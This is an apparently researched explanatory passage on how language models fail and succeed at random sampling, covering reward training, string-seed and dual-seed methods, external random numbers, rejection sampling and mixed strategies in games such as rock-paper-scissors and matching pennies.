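Suppose the target is 30% heads and 70% tails, and a group of ten answers splits 5 to 5. Each answer matches four of the other nine, a frequency of 0.444. The reward is therefore 2 × (0.3 − 0.444), or about −0.29, for each "Heads" and 2 × (0.7 − 0.444), or about +0.51, for each "Tails". GRPO subtracts the group's average of 0.11, which leaves −0.40 for each "Heads" and +0.40 for each "Tails", so the model shifts towards tails.

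If the next group contained only one "Heads", that answer would earn +0.60 before the subtraction, because none of the other nine matched it. The same word can thus earn a positive score in one group and a negative score in another, which is impossible when the reward depends on one answer alone. Subtracting the average does slightly favour fewer outcomes. Arabi and colleagues proved that with groups of 64, the size they used, this shifts the ideal result by at most 0.016 in TV.

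The size of the reward matters as well as its sign. In another run, the researchers gave each answer only +1, 0 or −1. This worked about as well as the full reward on most targets but failed on those with many rare outcomes. If an outcome should appear once in 1,000 answers, a group of 64 shows only whether it appeared at all, so it gets the same sign as an outcome that should appear once in 100. On these targets, the median TV ended at 0.60 with signs alone and 0.10 with the full reward.

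### How much the new reward repairs

Arabi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for about an hour on one graphics processor. For the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%. This correction required less randomness, so a method that only makes answers more varied would have made the coin worse.

Apart from one family with many rare outcomes, the median excess TV on the training targets fell from 0.48 to 0.10. It fell from 0.48 to 0.16 on targets from the same families with different parameters. The table shows the results for 100 targets from five families that the model had not trained on.

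| Method | Median excess TV | General knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward based on the other answers | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The third row shows fine-tuning with Zhang and colleagues' loss, which fitted the training targets better than the new reward and was also more accurate when only the parameters changed. But it badly damaged the model's other abilities, while the new reward left them almost unchanged. At least for this model, better sampling didn't require the trade-off that West and Potts suspected.

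The reward also worked on targets closer to ordinary use. Training on survey answers and on draws of coloured balls from an urn removed 80% to 92% of the model's excess TV on new prompts of both kinds. It removed 56% to 69% even when the prompt left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them, for example from a respondent's country. This time the model's general-knowledge score fell by 2.1 percentage points.

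Large errors remain. The trained model would still answer heads about eight times as often as it should for the 0.5% coin. On the unseen families, almost two thirds of the excess TV remained, even with prompts that listed the valid outcomes. Without the list, the model kept about three quarters of its improvement. On binomial and Poisson targets, which describe counts, its answers were far too spread out. The new reward had no clear advantage over the score for whole groups on the unseen families. All of these runs used one small model that answered immediately, so they don't show whether the method works for large models that reason first.

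The correction from training also depends on the sampling temperature. Baldelli et al. and Arabi et al. both measured their trained models at a temperature of 1. If a provider lowers the temperature, the corrected probabilities shift toward the likelier outcomes, which brings back part of the error for every uneven target distribution.

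## Can a model make random choices by writing text and computing from it?

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can ask it to write something before it answers. The sampler draws each token separately, so a long passage records many random draws, and the model can calculate its answer from them instead of choosing it in a single step.

Writing text first helps a model choose randomly only if the text differs from call to call and the answer depends on those differences. In Foster's tests, Gemma 4 often described an imagined draw in its reasoning but still chose the more likely letter every time.

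### Turning a string into a coin flip

*String Seed of Thought*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, describes a simple way to meet both conditions. The prompt tells the model to write a string of characters that looks complex and unpredictable, and then to base every random decision on the whole string. The prompt doesn't specify a calculation, so the model has to devise one.

When the researchers asked for a fair coin flip, DeepSeek-R1 wrote `7fG2#kL9!pY4@zR6%vD1*sN0&qX5$wT8`. Computers represent each character by a number, such as 55 for "7" and 102 for "f". The model's method was to add the numbers for all 32 characters and divide the total by 2, with remainder 0 meaning heads and 1 meaning tails. Thirteen of the numbers are odd, so the total is odd, and the model answered tails.

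For three equally likely options, a model can divide by 3 instead. For unequal probabilities, it can compare the number to a cutoff. To produce heads 30% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 turned a string into a number from 0 to 99 and chose heads if the number was below 30. It started from 0 and, for each character in the string, multiplied the current number by 256, added the character's code and kept only the last two digits. The first character, "8", gave 56. The second, "s", gave 56 × 256 + 115 = 14,451, which left 51. After the last character, the number was 29, so the model chose heads.

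Programmers call this a rolling hash. Unlike a sum, it depends on the order of the characters, so it can use more of the string's randomness. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify 1,200 of DeepSeek-R1's responses by method. DeepSeek-R1 mostly used sums when the target probabilities were equal and often switched to rolling hashes when they were unequal.

An improvised hash can have flaws. Because 256 and 100 are both multiples of 4, only the last character affects the final number's remainder when divided by 4. Depending on that character, the chance of heads is either 28% or 32%, even if all the other characters are perfectly random. This error is small compared with those in direct answers.

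### Why biased characters can give a fair coin

The characters don't have to be equally likely. Suppose that each one is odd with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others. With one character, the total is odd 60% of the time, so the coin is off by 0.1. With two, the total is even if both are odd (0.36) or both are even (0.16), which makes 0.52. The error has fallen to 0.02. Each further character multiplies it by 0.2, so after n characters

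error = ½ × 0.2ⁿ

With ten characters, the error is about 5 in 100 million.

The same thing happens with more options. *String Seed of Thought* proves a bound for M equally likely options, where M is a prime number and the characters are independent. For each character, let d be the TV between its remainder after division by M and an even split. Then

TV of the final choice ≤ ½ √(M − 1) × (2d₁)(2d₂)…(2dₙ)

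Each character multiplies the possible error by twice its distance d from an even split, so the error shrinks quickly as long as most characters have a d below one half. For the coin, M is 2 and every d is 0.1, which gives the formula above. A longer version of the bound covers values of M that aren't prime.

With this approach, the model also doesn't have to adjust for temperature when the target is uneven. The arithmetic sets the requested percentage after the string is sampled, so temperature matters only because it affects how much the strings vary. At a temperature of 0, every call would in principle produce the same string and the same answer.

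The weak point of this method is that the characters a model writes may not be independent of one another. After its opening "7", DeepSeek-R1's string repeats a pattern of lowercase letter, uppercase letter, digit and symbol, and no digit appears twice. If a model used all ten digits exactly once in every string, their total would be the same whatever their order, so they would add no randomness to the sum.

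Repeated strings are worse. Suppose a share r of all calls produce the same string, which gives tails, and the other calls split evenly. The share of tails is then r + (1 − r)/2, which is r/2 more than one half. If a fifth of the calls produce that string, the coin comes up tails 60% of the time. Making the string longer doesn't help if the whole string still repeats.

A shared opening is less harmful than a shared string because it adds the same amount to every total, and the later characters can still make the remainder random. *String Seed of Thought* has a second theorem, which uses a hash picked at random from a suitable family instead of a sum. It allows each character to depend on the earlier ones, provided that every possible character always keeps some minimum probability. A nearly fixed opening comes close to violating this condition, and a model that never uses some characters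 violates it.

### How well strings work

The researchers compared the string prompt with one that also asked for reasoning but didn't mention a string. The table gives the average TV over ten runs of 100 calls. The nine-way target gives one option a probability of 36% and each of the others 8%.

| | Fair coin | 30/70 coin | 10/20/70 choice | Nine-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no string | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
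| GPT-4o, string | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no string | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, string | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no string | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1, string | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Random number generator | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

On the uneven targets, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 without a string scored almost exactly what a model would score by always giving the most likely answer. The string reduced their errors on these targets by more than half, but both were still clearly less accurate than a random number generator. DeepSeek-R1, which writes long reasoning before it answers, came close to the generator on all four targets.

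DeepSeek-R1 also stayed close to the generator when the number of options rose to 64. The strongest alternative, using 50 different wordings of the prompt and shuffling the options, worked well for even target distributions but less well for uneven ones. Shuffling can cancel a preference for a position in the list, but that doesn't produce a requested imbalance.

Longer reasoning seems to help. When the model s1.1-32B picked whole numbers from 0 to 127, its picks were much more even with 30,000 tokens of reasoning than with 512. In another test, the model wrote 100 strings in turn at temperature 0, and longer reasoning produced more complex strings. But each request included the earlier strings, so the input changed every time. Complexity also isn't the same as randomness, since a model given an identical request at temperature 0 should write the same complex string again.

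A model can also use a string to vary its answers to open-ended requests, which don't come with a list of options. Asked for a fable about a lemur and a light bulb, DeepSeek-R1 used separate parts of its string to choose the setting, the lemur's temperament and the state of the bulb. On a benchmark of such requests, using a string raised the average number of distinct responses from 4.7 to 6.2 out of eight. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 without a string gave 5.6.

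### The strings are less random than they look

Later models don't always do so well with a single string. Guo, Lv and colleagues collected 1,000 strings of 16 characters from each of six models for *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (August 2026). Of the 95 characters the prompt allowed, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94, Claude Opus 4.6 used 68 and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29. The models tended to overuse digits and symbols such as # and @.

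This unevenness matters little for a coin flip, as the 0.6 example shows, but it matters more when a model sorts its total into 100 slots to follow a percentage. If the model draws from only 29 characters, each character's remainder can take at most 29 of the 100 possible values. Its d is then at least 0.71, and the theorem's bound grows with each added character. The total may still be spread almost evenly across the slots, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

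Guo and colleagues also found that when they asked Qwen3.5-27B for values from an exponential distribution, which describes waiting times, its supposedly independent strings repeatedly began with "K7mP9xQ2". If a model computes its number mainly from the first few characters, strings with the same opening will produce similar numbers, even if the rest differs.

The next table shows how well five models generated decimals spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov difference, the same measure that KS@100 uses. Each run had 200 answers, and a perfect sampler would average about 0.06 with that many.

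| Model | Direct answer | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

One string helped four of the models but made Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly worse. This test was harder than the original because the strings had only 16 characters and the models had to produce decimals instead of choosing among a few options. These results therefore don't contradict DeepSeek-R1's good results, but they show that those don't carry over to every model and task.

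### Comparing two strings

The last column of the table shows Dual-Seed Comparison, the remedy that Guo and colleagues propose. The model writes two strings of 16 characters and shuffles each one. At each position, it writes a 1 if the character in the first string has the higher number and a 0 otherwise. The 16 digits form a binary number from 0 to 65,535, which the model divides by 65,536 to get a decimal between 0 and 1. It then converts the decimal into a value from the target distribution.

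The comparison cancels out a preference for certain characters. If both characters are independent draws from the same distribution, the first is as likely to be higher than the second as it is to be lower, even if the model loves the symbol #. The only remaining bias comes from ties, which always count as 0. Let γ (gamma) be the probability that the two characters are the same, which is the sum of the squares of all the character probabilities:

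γ = Σ p(a)²

The two characters differ with a probability of 1 − γ, and the first is higher in half of those cases, so

probability of a 1 = (1 − γ) / 2

A 1 appears 49.5% of the time with 95 equally likely characters (γ = 1/95) and 48.3% of the time with 29. The bias becomes serious only if a few characters dominate. If one character made up half of each string, ties would occur at least a quarter of the time, so a 1 would appear at most 37.5% of the time.

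Guo and colleagues kept this bias because breaking ties at random would require an outside source of randomness. Skipping tied positions and comparing extra characters instead would remove the bias under the same assumptions, but it would need longer strings.

The bigger risk is that the two strings aren't independent. The model has the first string in its context when it writes the second, and both may follow habits about which characters go in which positions. If the first string always started with a digit and the second with a letter, the first comparison would always give 0, because digits have lower numbers than letters. That comparison decides whether the final decimal is above or below one half, so every decimal would be below one half.

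The shuffling step is meant to break up such habits, and it greatly reduced the error. To isolate its effect, the researchers had a program do all the later arithmetic correctly. When the task was to pick numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, shuffling lowered the error from 0.34 to 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.29 to 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a program also generated the strings, Claude's error fell to about 0.06, as low as a perfect sampler's. Most of the remaining error came from the strings the models wrote.

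Mistakes in arithmetic did surprisingly little harm. MiniMax-M2.5 carried out the full comparison correctly in fewer than a quarter of its responses, yet its final values were usually about as evenly spread as its comparisons. A wrong calculation can still give varied results if the mistakes don't favour particular answers. But some mistakes did favour particular answers. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to convert its decimals into a beta distribution (a lopsided bell shape), errors in that last step raised its distance from the target from 0.12 to 0.22.

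Using two strings gave the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov difference in 24 of the 25 combinations of five models and five continuous targets. A simpler version without the shuffle also helped with exam questions. Qwen3.5-9B put the correct answer at C in 64% of questions when it chose the position directly, 38% with one string and 25% with two. The results were worse for descriptions of people that should have followed census proportions, where the share of Hispanic people fell from 48% to 30% against a target of 20%.

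### Why other written procedures failed

Writing a string and computing a choice from it helped some models, including GPT-4o. This seems to conflict with the results of Jang and colleagues, whose two step-by-step prompts helped GPT-4o only slightly.

The first prompt listed four steps, including simulating a draw mentally, but required the model to apply them silently and respond with only the result. Because the model wrote nothing before its answer, sampling could not add any randomness for it to use, and the choice still depended on the probabilities of the answer itself.

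The second prompt told GPT-4o to write out the cumulative probabilities, write a random number between 0 and 1, and pick the option whose range contained it. For a choice between A at 70% and B at 30%, any number below 0.7 means A. Over 200 calls, GPT-4o's numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65. It applied the rule correctly every time, so it always answered A.

On some other targets, the model's answer usually didn't match its own number. The two matched in only 37.5% of responses for an even choice from 1 to 5, and in 20% for an uneven five-way choice.

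Jang and colleagues conclude that a written sampling procedure can't fix the failure, because the random number inside it is biased too. That explains their results, but it doesn't apply to every written procedure. When a model uses a random decimal to make a 70/30 choice, only the first digit after the decimal point matters, so a bias in that digit biases the answer. In a sum of 32 characters, every character counts equally, and a bias in each one can almost disappear from the total.

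Gu and colleagues found a problem similar to that of repeated strings when they asked models to choose a seed for a random number generator and then work through the generator's steps. The models favoured certain seeds. If 40% of calls chose the seed 42, all of those calls would give the same answer, even with a perfect generator. A long string makes a better seed than a short number because an exact repeat is less likely, but it doesn't help if a model keeps writing the same string.

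### Supplying the randomness from outside

If a model's own text isn't random enough, the person or program calling the model can supply the randomness instead. In *String Seed of Thought*, putting a new random string in each prompt also made DeepSeek-R1 more accurate, though on uneven targets it did better with strings it wrote itself. The researchers suggest that a model writes strings that are easier for it to use.

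Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt instead. In one example, Qwen3 32B received 0.639 and had to choose among seven colours with equal probability. It multiplied the number by 7, which gives about 4.5, and rounded down to 4. It then chose purple, which was number 4 in the list, counting from 0. For a bell curve, the model treated the number in the prompt as a share of the area under the curve and found the value with that share below it. Given 0.025, a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1, it calculated −24.96.

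The researchers repeated this test with Qwen3 models of six sizes. All four models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test of whether they picked evenly from 0 to 9. They had the same p-value of 0.23, which suggests that they converted the same inputs in the same way. Only the three models with at least 8 billion parameters passed the test for the bell curve. Gemini 3.0 Pro could also convert numbers into a mixture of two bell curves.

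A caller who already knows the options and their probabilities could let a program make the choice. Giving the model a random number is more useful when the model has to decide what the probabilities should be. Research from March 2026 found that frontier models can take an action at a low rate when told the rate, but do worse when they must work it out themselves.

Models can also simulate a random number generator without running any code. Gu and colleagues gave models the code of a simple generator, with a different seed for each call, and checked their results against the real program. For digits from 0 to 9, Qwen3-1.7B gave the correct output 21% of the time, Qwen3-4B 93% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. Sampling from a bell curve was harder because each result needed two random values, and the models made mistakes multiplying the very large numbers involved in computing the second. Even when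 it works, this approach takes a lot of written reasoning to produce one random value.

Letting a model run code does not guarantee random choices. Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and the models wrote sensible code that called Python's random number function. Separate calls still returned the same values, probably because the sandbox started with the same seed each time. A user who checked only one response would not have noticed the problem.

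The researchers then told the models to set a different seed on each run, for example from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did this reliably and sampled correctly. Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the line that sets the seed, and calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls, so that each request continues the same random sequence instead of restarting it.

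### Letting the model accept or reject an answer

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, divide the work differently. Their method, verbalized rejection sampling, adapts a standard statistical technique in which one source proposes values and a second step discards some of them. Suppose that the target is "1" 30% of the time and "0" the rest. The procedure has four steps:

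1. A program flips a fair coin to propose either "1" or "0".
2. The prompt describes the target, explains that the proposal came from a fair coin, and states the proposed value.
3. The model reasons about the proposal and replies "T" to accept it or "F" to reject it.
4. If the model accepts, the program records the proposed value. If not, the program flips again and sends a new prompt.

The correct probability of accepting a value x depends on its target probability P(x) and its probability of being proposed, Q(x):

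A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x))

Here M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x), which keeps every acceptance probability at or below 1. In this example, M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The model should therefore always accept "0" and accept "1" with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or about 43%. In 1,000 proposals, it would accept about 500 zeros and 214 ones, so ones would make up about 30% of the accepted values.

The model still has to make a random choice when the program proposes "1", and models often get such choices wrong. But the program's coin supplies some of the randomness, so errors in the model's choice have less effect on the result. If the model accepted "1" 53% of the time instead of 43%, ones would make up about 35% of the accepted values instead of about 30%.

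Xiao and colleagues tested four models on every whole-number target from 0% to 100%, with 100 values for each. Llama 3.1 70B's average TV fell from 0.20 with direct requests to 0.06 with this method. A perfect sampler would score about 0.03 with 100 values. The other three models, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, also improved. Simply stating the probabilities of both outcomes instead of one had also reduced Llama's error, but the best wording differed between models.

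To find out how much of the gain came from the program's coin, the researchers removed it. They always proposed "1", chose the target so that the correct acceptance rate equalled the rate they wanted, and treated the model's decision as the random result. Llama's average error was 0.12, lower than for direct requests but about twice that of the full method. So some of the gain came from the wording of the prompt, and the rest depended on the outside coin and the rejection procedure.

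The wording helped even though Llama often left M out of its calculation, so the benefit didn't come from using the correct formula. When the prompt told Llama to include M, the error rose from 0.12 to 0.18 without the coin and from 0.06 to 0.07 with the full method. The study doesn't explain why the incorrect calculation worked better.

The method also offers less protection when the target is rare. Xiao and colleagues derive how biased the model's decisions can be before the method might do worse than a direct request with the same bias. When a fair coin generates the proposals, the limit is about 43 percentage points for a 30% target but only about 5 points for a 5% target. At 5%, the model has to accept only about 5% of the proposed "1"s, which is almost as difficult as producing a "1" 5% of the time directly.

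## Can models randomize in games?

In a game, a model usually has to find the target distribution itself, whereas a prompt that asks for heads 30% of the time provides it. The model has to notice that a predictable choice would lose, work out how often to make each move, and then choose moves at those rates, and it can fail at any of these steps.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses the same move, or repeats a pattern, loses every round once the opponent notices. The player can avoid this with a mixed strategy, which gives each move a set probability. If the player chooses each move with probability one third, independently of earlier rounds, any move the opponent makes is equally likely to win, tie or lose. The opponent gains nothing by knowing the strategy, and the player breaks even on average.

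Any mix other than equal thirds can be beaten. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities R, P and S, and a win scores +1 and a loss −1. An opponent who always plays paper then earns R − S per round on average, because paper beats rock and loses to scissors. Always playing scissors earns P − R, and always playing rock earns S − P. These three amounts add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when R, P and S are equal.

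*The Illusion of Randomness* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 played rock in 67 of 100 rock-paper-scissors games. An opponent who always played paper against it would win 67% of rounds and lose at most 33%, for an average of at least 0.34 more wins than losses per round.

Game theorists call a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time.

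### Seeing that a game calls for randomness

In an old Chinese story, the general Tian Ji races three horses against the king's. Each of the king's horses is slightly faster than Tian Ji's horse of the same class, so Tian Ji loses every race if both sides enter their horses from best to worst. On an adviser's suggestion, he runs his worst horse against the king's best, his best against the king's second, and his second against the king's worst, and wins two of the three races.

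The trick works only because the king's order is predictable. Tian Ji wins the contest in only one of the six ways to pair the horses, so a king who entered his horses in random order would win five contests out of six.

Research from 2025 turned this story into a game for language models. The system offered to make a random choice for the model, so the game tested only whether the model decided to randomize. Weaker models made fixed choices whatever the prompt, while stronger ones randomized more when the prompt included a hint to do so.

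The way a prompt describes a game can also hide the need for randomness. Yang and Zhang wrote a game in which a startup must choose between a luxury product and an affordable one, while a larger rival that wants to drive it out of business chooses between the same two. The startup earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if both choose the same. Its safest plan is to choose luxury with 60% probability. It then earns an average of $6 million whatever the rival does, since 0.6 × 10 and 0.4 × 15 are both 6.

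The models mostly tried to outguess the rival instead. In one response, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the rival would expect the startup to try for the $15 million and would choose affordable to block it, so the startup should choose luxury. But a rival that anticipated this reasoning would also choose luxury and leave the startup with nothing, and the guessing could continue indefinitely. As Yang and Zhang changed the payoffs, the models' choices varied erratically.

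### Computing the odds and acting on them

Matching pennies is the simplest game that calls for a mixed strategy. Two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the other player wins if they differ. With equal stakes, both should play heads half the time.

Unequal stakes make the odds harder to find. In Yang and Zhang's version, the matcher wins or loses $1.50 after choosing heads and $1.00 after choosing tails. If the matcher plays heads with probability p, the opponent's average earnings are:

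heads: −1.50p + 1.00(1 − p)

tails: 1.50p − 1.00(1 − p)

The matcher is safe only if these are equal, because otherwise the opponent can profit by always making the better choice. They are equal at p = 0.4, so the matcher should play heads 40% of the time.

*Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) showed that an early model, Mistral v0.3, could both miscalculate the odds and fail to act on them. The model correctly described the 50/50 equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies, but it played heads in 77.9% of 1,000 calls. When the prompt told it to play the equilibrium, the share rose to 81.6%. In rock-paper-scissors without that instruction, it never played paper.

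Asking the model to write a program solved the problem for the ordinary games, since the program used Python's random number function. Silva then changed one payoff in matching pennies so that the model should have played heads one time in five. The model's program played heads half the time, because the model had given the random number generator the wrong odds.

By November 2025, models could compute such odds. Yang and Zhang report that the models they tested derived the right strategy for the $1.50 game but didn't carry it out. As the stakes changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 jumped from almost always choosing one side to almost always choosing the other. They did the same when a prompt stated the frequency outright. The responses of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 followed irregular curves that didn't match the right strategy either.

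Guo and colleagues had 20 models each play 100 separate games of rock-paper-scissors at temperature 1. The prompt told each model to reason about the Nash equilibrium and then choose a move. All 20 stated that each move should have a probability of one third. The table gives the total variation distance (TV) between that target and the distribution of moves that some of the models played. A perfect sampler would average about 0.06 over 100 games, and a player who always made the same move would score 0.667.

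| Model | TV from an even mix |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.107 |
| GPT-4o | 0.163 |
| o1 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.257 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.397 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.637 |
| o3-mini | 0.647 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0.667 |

Newer or more capable models didn't reliably do better. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the older models, came closest to the target.

Eleven of the 20 models favoured rock in all six possible orders of the three words. Guo and colleagues found that "paper" was more common than "rock" in all seven text collections they searched, so the models don't favour rock simply because it is the most common of the three words. People also slightly favour rock, and the models may have learned this habit from them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models' choices stayed uneven when meaningless ten-letter strings replaced the names of the moves.

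With those strings, a move's position in the list strongly affected how often the models chose it. In a larger game with seven equally good options, o1 chose the first one 71% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 73%, compared with a target of 14%. In the ordinary game, GPT-4.5 tended to play the move that beats whichever one the prompt listed first, such as paper about 70% of the time when rock came first. It appeared to treat the first move listed as the opponent's likely choice. An opponent who knew this could usually win by playing scissors when the list began with rock.

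### Do models use a random number generator when they have one?

These experiments don't show whether models would play well if they could randomize accurately. Foster tested this in November 2026 by giving six models an optional tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1.

Foster used a version of matching pennies that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had tested on people in 2001. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's prize and then Column's.

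| | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Top | $800, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row chooses Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

Row should choose Top half the time, whatever the size of Row's large prize, because Row's odds have to make Left and Right equally good for Column, whose prizes are always $100 or $200. Column should adjust to Row's $800 prize instead. If Column chooses Left with probability q, Row earns an average of 800q + 100(1 − q) from Top and 100q + 200(1 − q) from Bottom. These are equal when q is one eighth, so Column should choose Left one eighth of the time.

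Without the tool, all six models reasoned before they answered, and the large prize biased their choices. As Row, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Similarly, 96% of people chose Top in Goeree and Holt's experiment.

When Foster reduced the $800 prize to $200, which makes the game symmetrical, the models chose Top about half the time overall, but this wasn't a mixed strategy either. Gemma 4 chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. The totals were even only because Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts.

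The models often worked out the equilibrium in their written reasoning. Foster read a random sample of 68 replies from games with a large prize. In all the sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and all those from Claude Haiku 5.5 as Column, the model computed the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. Some replies chose the action with the higher equilibrium probability. Others noted that both actions would earn the same on average and chose the one that gave the two players more in total. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

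This reasoning has some merit. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium odds, Top and Bottom earn the same on average, so a player who plays once loses nothing by choosing either one. Foster's prompt described a one-time decision and didn't tell the models to randomize. But a model that reasons this way tends to reach the same answer on every call, so an opponent who has seen other copies of the model play can predict its choice, even the first time the two play the game.

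The next table shows the models' results when they had the tool. The error is the average gap between the observed and equilibrium frequencies, in percentage points. The last column gives the error with the tool in Foster's two-letter task, where the prompt stated the odds.

| Model | Used the tool in games with a large prize | Error in all games | Error with stated odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | nearly always | 2.2 | 2.1 |
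| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% (largest prize only) | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 19.1 | 0.9 |

When the prompt stated the odds, every model used the tool almost every time and matched the target about as well as a perfect sampler would. In the game, their results differed widely. Gemma 4 had the smallest error with stated odds but the largest when the game had a large prize, where it rarely used the tool. It could use the tool in a game, since it had done so in 98% of its decisions in the symmetrical version. Nemotron nearly always drew a random number, but its choices as Column were still far from the equilibrium, so access to randomness didn't give it the right odds.

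To test whether an opponent could profit from these errors, Foster chose the opponent's best fixed move using half of each model's replies and tested it on the other half. Against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron, the opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than it would in equilibrium. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, Foster found no statistically detectable gain.

### What a biased choice costs

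The cost can be much higher when an attacker needs to find only one weak point. In the four-server patrol that Gu and colleagues designed, the attacker's best target is the server that the model inspects least often, so

attacker's success rate = 1 − smallest inspection probability

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest can't be more than one quarter. The best defence therefore lets the attacker succeed 75% of the time, and only an even split achieves this.

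The attacker's success rate was 99.9% against both Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash. A random patrol stops one attack in four, whereas Gemini 3 Flash would stop about one in 29 and the other two about one in 1,000. Chance explains almost none of this difference. Over the same 1,024 calls, the attacker would succeed about 77% of the time against a perfectly random patrol, because some server always comes up slightly less often than the others.

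The prompt asked for equal probabilities, so the models didn't have to work out that they should randomize or compute the odds. They failed only to choose with equal probability. But the attacker in this task is a formula, not a real opponent.

*String Seed of Thought* includes a test in which a model played rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs designed to find patterns in an opponent's moves and adapt to them. Each match had 100 games, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The programs saw the full history of both players' moves, but the model saw none of it.

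When the model could choose its moves freely, it consistently lost. Telling it to choose randomly helped, but the programs still found patterns to exploit. When the model wrote a random-looking string and computed its move from that, its average score was close to zero.

A purely random player can expect to average no better than zero, even against a weak opponent. The score of a single 100-game match still varies, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. Beating a predictable opponent requires spotting its pattern, which the model couldn't do without the history. So the result shows that the string method can protect a model from exploitation, but it doesn't show that the method makes the model a strong player.

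### Games between copies of the same model

Many systems run several copies of one model at once, and the effect of a shared bias depends on the game. At Foster's largest prize, Gemini 3.8 Flash almost always chose Top as Row and Right as Column. If it played against itself with the prizes shown above, Row would usually earn $100, when Bottom would have earned $200.

The problem is clearest when two copies have to make different choices, such as two robots that should search different rooms and can't communicate. If both are deterministic and receive the same information, they choose the same room every time and always fail. If each chooses the first room with probability p, they succeed when one chooses it and the other doesn't:

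chance of success = 2p(1 − p)

Suppose two copies of a model must choose different options, and each picks the first of two options with probability p. Their chance of success is highest at p = 0.5, where they succeed half the time. If each copy picks one option 90% of the time, they succeed in only 18% of attempts. If they can try again after a collision, fair coins resolve half of the remaining cases on each attempt, so they succeed within five attempts about 97% of the time, while two deterministic copies would keep colliding.

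In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested 13 models on several kinds of one-round game. They told each model that it was playing a copy of itself. Each copy gave a probability for every action, and the researchers calculated the expected payoff from these. On their scale, 0 is the payoff of a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, 1 is the best possible joint result and −1 is the worst.

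Many of the 11 models with downloadable weights did well when the players had to choose the same action. The game in which they had to choose different actions was the hardest, and several models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 on it. In the simplest such game, a score of −0.5 means succeeding a quarter of the time, as two copies would if each chose the same option about 85% of the time. Knowing that the other player was a copy didn't lead these models to randomize evenly.

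The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly every kind of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when the players had to choose differently. Good randomization can't explain this score, because two copies with identical prompts and two options succeed at most half the time on average, so something must have distinguished the copies. The researchers queried one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, and the models likely used these labels to take different roles.

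The study doesn't describe a comparison in which the models weren't told the other player's identity, so it can't show whether knowing it helped the commercial models or hurt the others.

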